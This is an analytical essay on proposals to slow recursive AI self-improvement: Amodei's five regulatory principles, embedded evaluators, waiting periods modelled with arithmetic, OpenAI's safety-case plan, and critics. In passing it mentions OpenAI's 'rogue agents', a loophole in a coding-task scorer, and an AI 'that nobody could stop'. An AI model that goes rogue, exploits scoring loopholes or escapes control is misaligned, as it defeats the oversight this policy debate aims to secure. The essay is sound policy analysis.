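In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan say the letter rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow down is a good response. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards automation but are less sure how much automation would speed up capabilities. They favor a form of pacing that sets danger thresholds in advance. When a company crosses one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest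 research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense until recently, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from weak ones. Now they could learn a great deal from current models, he argues, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

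An embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but has much the same access as an employee. The arrangement is based on banking supervision, where some government supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that evaluators could enter the company's offices, use its systems, read its internal risk assessments and publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. They would examine the training process as well as finished models.

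Without evaluators, nobody outside a company can confirm that it has kept a promise to delay a training run or keep a new model away from research. Mowshowitz praises the companies' commitment to give evaluators full access but thinks they have not honored it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also lack the state power that bank supervisors have. If they find something alarming, they can only report it, and only as far as the restrictions allow.

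The second step raises a legal problem because competitors who agree to slow down together may look like a cartel. Amodei therefore suggests limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety.

### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law based on these ideas. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants to slow it enough to navigate it safely. The table draws on the fuller accounts of the essay in Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

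| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclosure of serious incidents | Has begun assessing the risks of internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block release, training or internal use | Works with METR and government testing bodies |
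| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Has admitted evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Power to stop training or deployment if capabilities pass a threshold without matching safety | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

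The rules would apply only to frontier companies. States could set stricter ones, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for negligence.

The power over training and internal use is a change from June, when Amodei modelled regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration and focused on blocking or reversing releases. Unlike an unsafe aircraft, which endangers the public mainly once it flies, an AI model used inside a company might do harm, or pass a flaw to its successor, without ever being released, so checks made only at release would come too late.

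The fifth principle is the least specific. Amodei prefers safety thresholds to a cap on compute, but he doesn't say where to set them and leaves that to a qualified agency. The plan's effect depends heavily on where the agency sets them.

Within hours, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman accept that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, developers would agree on shared standards and show that their safeguards are adequate before reaching each new capability threshold. This resembles a safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas in ordinary testing a model may pass because nobody has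 found a problem.

But someone has to judge a safety case. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives the government no specific role. If a company both writes its safety case and helps set the standard for judging it, the public gains little beyond what voluntary commitments already offer.

### How much a waiting period would slow the loop

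Amodei's fourth principle directly addresses recursive self-improvement. He wants to prevent only the full, unsupervised form. AI companies could still use models for routine work such as filtering data, as they have long done. He would require a waiting period before a more capable model could help improve the next one. An agency could extend this period substantially, and safety research would be exempt throughout.

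How much a waiting period delays a company depends on what the company does during it. Suppose a company trains a new model every 60 days, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, but each successor takes 1.5 times as much work, so the pace stays constant. If the company has to wait 14 days before using a new model, it can carry on with the older one. In those 14 days, the older model does the work the new one would have done in about nine, so the company loses only about five days, and the next model arrives after about 65 days instead of 60.

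In general, if the wait lasts w days and each new model speeds up research by a factor g, the next model arrives after

60 + w(1 − 1/g) days

The formula holds as long as the older model does not finish the job before the wait ends. When it does finish first, as in the 90-day case in the first row, the table gives the result for a company that always uses the newest model the rule allows.

| Research speed with each new model, compared with the last | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
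|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 63 days | 72 days | 78 days |
| 1.5 times | 65 days | 80 days | 90 days |
| 2 times | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| All capability research stops during the wait | 74 days | 120 days | 150 days |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly change the pace in this example. A 90-day wait would lengthen each generation by about 30% to 75%, unless the company stopped all its capability research. The rule slows development more when each new model is a much better researcher than the last, so it would have little effect on an ordinary software company and much more on a runaway loop of self-improvement.

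A wait also limits how fast the loop can run, because no model could contribute to another until its wait was over, however quickly a company could train them. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It would work that way only if it were long compared with the time a round would otherwise take.

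The delay is also meant to let people study a new model before it shapes its successor. Two weeks may be enough to run a standard set of tests, but OpenAI took about ten weeks to understand its rogue agents. That work would have fit within a 90-day delay but not a 60-day one.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of Claude led to an AI that nobody could stop, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. He calls the assumption of six generations optimistic, and the calculation also assumes no progress during the waits. If research continued with older models, the delay would be only about 28 days. The legal proposal would give a delay of 120 to 180 days on the same basis, which is still less time than Congress usually needs to pass a law.

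The rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by releasing improvements to its researchers in steps too small to trigger it. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. If an engineer uses a new model to fix a loophole in a program that scores coding tasks, the next model may become both more honest and better at coding. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. The exemption is still worth having, because the automated alignment experiments suggest that a strong model may be the best tool for correcting a stronger one. But embedded evaluators would need to see what the model was working on, and someone outside the company would have to decide whether doubtful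 cases qualified.

The same article points out that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's six-week delay either, since nobody else saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus as a risk to investors. This disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, but less impressive as a new sacrifice for safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and to move staff from building capabilities to safety work.

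### Critics who find the limits too weak

In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". This is fair criticism of the waiting period, since AI could become a much better researcher without violating it. It is less fair to the second and fifth principles, which would let regulators stop a training run. Whether regulators would do so depends on thresholds that nobody has written.

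Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project question whether anyone could write them. They argue that approving models case by case will fail because scientists and regulators don't know how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. Companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about risk reports, which he finds revealing when a company writes them in good faith but easy to game when it doesn't. These objections are strong because the main evidence would come from alignment tests, which even safety researchers don't trust to show that a new kind of model is safe. But the objections are at least as good a reason to make developers prove their case, with a long wait when the evidence is unclear, as to give up on testing.

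The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. A pause is easier to enforce than a judgement about each model, because inspectors would look for large training runs rather than subtle flaws. But the permanent ban would require someone to decide when a system had become superintelligent, and it would bind only American developers.

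Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that the company had answered this argument in June, saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that if only one company stopped, others would race ahead. Google's conduct gives that answer some support, since it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic was delaying its next model. But the answer is a better argument for a law that binds every company than for a trial of only 14 days, because Anthropic could delay far longer and remain competitive.

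### Critics who fear the regulator

The opposite complaint is that such rules would protect the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices known for their long queues. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments, while a new competitor may not. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) also reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget.

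The exemption answers most of the complaint about start-ups, but it helps less when a company is about to reach the frontier and would have to meet every requirement at once. The waiting period favours challengers, because a leader that cannot use its best model for 90 days is easier to catch. The requirements for licensed testers and agreed industry standards are more likely to favour incumbents, who would have the most influence over how regulators write them.

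Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, sees the regulator itself as the danger. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control a kill switch. An agency that can halt any training run could threaten a developer that refuses to build surveillance tools for the government. It could also approve a friendly company's models quickly while holding back its rivals, helping to create the kind of exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

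This is a better reason to design the agency carefully than to have no agency. The US government already has considerable power over AI companies, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed, and a law could limit that power as well as extend it. Mynavi News notes that Amodei wants any ban on training or internal use to follow clear procedures. Abuse would be harder if the agency had to publish its reasons, report to both parties in Congress and face fast appeals in court. Splitting the tests between several licensed bodies would prevent any single official from controlling the evidence. A power to stop a model is also less dangerous in one respect than a power to give it orders, because an official who can only stop a model cannot use it as an army.

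Others doubt that Anthropic means what Amodei writes. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from the company. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws, a step the November essay opposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, calls the essay very good but says Anthropic lobbies like a company that wants to race with as little democratic oversight as possible.

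His charge is too sweeping, because Anthropic also supported the state transparency laws. But the draft and the essay are hard to reconcile, and the draft was the one meant for legislators. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

### Rivals abroad and politics at home

The main argument in Washington against any slowdown in AI development is that China could catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has cited this risk to argue for lighter rules and has warned that strict ones would slow American progress.

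The waiting-period example gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead an American company would lose. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait means the company makes about eight months of progress in a year instead of twelve. A Chinese developer that started seven months behind and kept up the American company's old pace would be only three months behind a year later. A 60-day wait would leave a gap of four months, and the 14-day trial would shorten the lead by less than a month. The loss could be smaller, because developers who copy the leader have less to copy when the leader slows down.

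Amodei wants to slow China too, by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off its remote access to data centres abroad, and protecting model weights from theft. If these measures worked, they could preserve enough of an American lead to allow for a mandatory wait. They would also give Beijing another reason to doubt that American caution was meant for everyone's benefit. A country that gives up three or four months of potential progress in a year cannot keep doing so for long, so a mandatory wait would eventually need either a matching wait in China or controls that keep working.

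The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, while Republicans have followed Trump in dismissing it. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a Trump veto, and his term lasts until January 2029, after the dates that several forecasters now give for automating AI research. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have also had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

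A federal law therefore looks unlikely to pass in time unless the president changes his mind, perhaps after a serious incident. The states can move sooner, so it matters whether Congress overrides them. California already demands information about internal models from the companies based there, and it could in principle add a waiting period or let its officials refuse a training run.

Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next frontier model in January, when the new Congress meets, unless it decides its security and alignment work needs longer. No American law will require it to wait before using that model to help build another, so the only waiting period will be the 14 days it has set itself.
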